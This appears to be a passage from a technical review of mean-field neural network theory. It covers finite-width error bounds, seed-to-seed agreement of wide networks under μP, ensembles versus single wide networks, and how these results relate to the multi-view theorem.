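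Early bounds on the finite-width error grew exponentially with training time. Later bounds did not grow with time, but they contained a constant that could grow exponentially as τ shrank. *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (Nitanda, 2024) removed that constant from the bound at the optimum. With m units, the lowest objective value per unit exceeds the infinite-width value by at most LR²/(2m), where L is now an upper bound on the curvature of the loss and R is an upper bound on the typical size of a unit's output. If both are 1, the excess is at most 0.005 with 100 units. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended the 1/m error to networks still in training, with additional terms for the remaining training time and the step size.

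The guarantee for predictions is much weaker. The bound on the squared difference between a trained network's output and the infinite-width output falls only as 1/√m. If L and R are 1 and τ is 0.01, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 takes about 32 million units, whereas 100 independent units would be enough. The bound probably overstates the dependence between units.

Averaging several networks of m units each gives one network with more units. According to the same theory, averaging reduces the random part of the error, but the error bound also contains a term of order 1/m that averaging does not reduce. So an ensemble of narrow networks may not match one wide network.

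### What remains random

The entropy theorems show that the distribution of units and the function are unique, but each unit is still drawn at random from that distribution. In the example with two kinds of unit, a network with 100 independent units typically has 45 to 55 that compute 2x₁, so its prediction at (1, 0) is between 0.9 and 1.1. With 10,000 units, the prediction is typically between 0.99 and 1.01.

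The CKA between two such networks approaches 1, because a layer's kernel is an average over its units. Matching the networks unit by unit can still fail. If the optimal distribution is spread over many dimensions, a unit in one network may have no close counterpart even among thousands of units in the other. The low share of universal neurons in GPT-2 models is therefore compatible with the models sharing a distribution of units, but it is not evidence that they do.

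### Tests on real networks

In practice, most training adds no noise to the weights, but very wide networks trained from different seeds can still agree. Each seed's random initial weights form nearly the same distribution, and without noise the same starting distribution leads to the same path during training. The result still depends on that starting distribution.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, looked for this agreement in deep image and language networks, which the uniqueness theorems do not cover. They scaled the output and learning rates so that features keep changing at any width, a scheme known as the maximal update parameterisation (μP). They then compared loss curves, the scores given to the correct label on individual inputs, and internal kernels with those of the widest network. The necessary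 width depended on the task:

| Data | Training | Width at which networks nearly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes with heavy augmentation | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | one pass | about 4,000 |

The variance between seeds fell in inverse proportion to the width. In the image networks, the inputs to the units of one layer followed a Gaussian distribution before training. After training, their distribution was clearly different but almost the same at every width, so the features had changed, and the population of units had changed in the same way at each width. With the scaling that leads to the lazy regime, a small convolutional network did not show this agreement between widths over the same range.

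On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks followed the wider ones at first and then fell behind, so the width needed for agreement grew with training time. Late in training, the remaining loss gap shrank as a power of the width, with an exponent that differed between tasks, whereas the simplest mean-field correction predicts 1/width.

Reusing the data caused larger deviations. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images, the differences in test loss vanished at the largest widths, but the differences in training loss did not. With 50,000 images and half the labels wrong, test results differed strongly between widths, the variance between seeds was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

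On fresh data, a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones, which fits the theory's prediction of an error that averaging does not remove. In a simplified model, the tangent kernels of narrow networks placed more of the target function in directions that train slowly. An exception is the work of Kim and colleagues, where small ensembles of language models beat the estimated limit for any single model. But those models trained repeatedly on the same text, which is the setting where networks of different widths stop agreeing.

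The experiments from 2023 used small models by present standards, and later tests support their results only in part. *Sliding Networks* (2026) trained small residual networks for 1,000 updates, with eight seeds at each width, and measured a set of inner products of internal activations and gradients. As the width rose from 64 to 1,024, the typical standard deviation of these inner products between seeds fell from 0.138 to 0.040 with stochastic gradient descent and from 0.193 to 0.060 with Adam. These are 3.5-fold and 3.2-fold falls, compared with the fourfold fall expected if variance were inversely proportional to width. With stochastic gradient descent, the last doubling of width lowered the standard deviation only from 0.0403 to 0.0398.

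Nitanda, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B eight times with noise, using LoRA add-ons that act like a layer of 32 units. The best single version averaged 85.3 per cent accuracy across eight reasoning tests, and a version with the averaged add-ons reached 87.3 per cent. The theory does not cover these models, but the gain shows that the separate runs had learned usefully different things at this small width.

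*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from five seeds at each of the five sizes in the PolyPythias collection of van der Wal and colleagues. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, when the models began to use context, models from different seeds grew less alike even though all of them were improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster at larger sizes. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. The sizes differ in more than width, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of width.

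Agreement also depended on the word. Predictions of frequent words and function words such as "the" converged well, while predictions of rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at initialisation. For a token in the middle of the ranking, the divergence was 0.41, which means that words drawn from one model's predictions are on geometric average about 1.5 times as probable under that model as under the other.

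### Why multi-view networks can still differ

The uniqueness of the optimal distribution has a direct consequence for data with two equivalent features per class. If exchanging the two features leaves the data unchanged, exchanging them in the optimal population gives another optimal population. There is only one, so it must contain both features equally. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, however, each network learns only one of the two. The results do not contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions:

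| | Multi-view theorem | Entropy theorems | Experiments of Vyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | at most k per class, for k classes | grows without limit | 128 to about 4,000 where networks agreed |
| Effect of one unit | can settle a class's score | 1/m of the output | shrinks as the width grows |
| Initial weights | small and random | almost any | random, on a scale that suits the width |
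| Noise added to the weights | none | at every step | none |
| Data | a fixed set, repeated until the network fits it | fixed or fresh | agreement mainly on fresh data |

The effect of a single unit explains why adding units does not solve the problem in Allen-Zhu and Li's setting. Their network adds up its units' outputs without dividing by their number, so the best-aligned unit can decide which feature wins. In the mean-field scaling, a single unit has little influence, and the outcome depends on averages over all the units. For random Gaussian weights and two equally strong features, the typical gap between the features at the start is:

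| Units per class | Gap between the best-aligned units | Gap between the average squared alignments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 0.13% |

The lead of the best-aligned unit hardly shrinks with width, and training magnifies it. If each alignment a grows at the rate a³ from a very small value, a lead of 4 per cent lets the leading one reach the activation's threshold while the other has grown less than fourfold. When the outcome depends on averages over the units, a wide network starts almost exactly balanced and both features grow together, provided the initial scale stays fixed as the width increases.

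The supply of training data matters too. In the multi-view theorem, the network can memorise the few training examples that lack the feature it has learned. If fresh examples of this kind kept arriving, memorising them would not help. The network would keep getting a gradient towards the missing feature and should eventually learn it, if training lasted long enough. Averaging still helped the wide ResNet-28-10 networks, perhaps partly because they trained many times on the same photographs.

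Today's large language models resemble the mean-field setting in some respects. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) note in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* that such models seldom repeat their full training set. They are also thousands of units wide, and GPT-3 already had a width of 12,288 in 2020. But they train for far longer than one pass through Wikitext-103 and on a much harder task, both of which raise the width needed for agreement between seeds. Their training also lacks the added noise that the uniqueness theorems require, and random batches do not supply the same kind of noise.

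The uneven agreement between Pythia models trained from different seeds suggests that one model may be in both regimes. Common patterns supply a steady gradient, so models learn them whatever the seed. Rare patterns supply little gradient, as do the few examples that lack the learned feature in the multi-view theorem, so the seed may determine which rare patterns a model learns. Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their largest model was far smaller than current ones.
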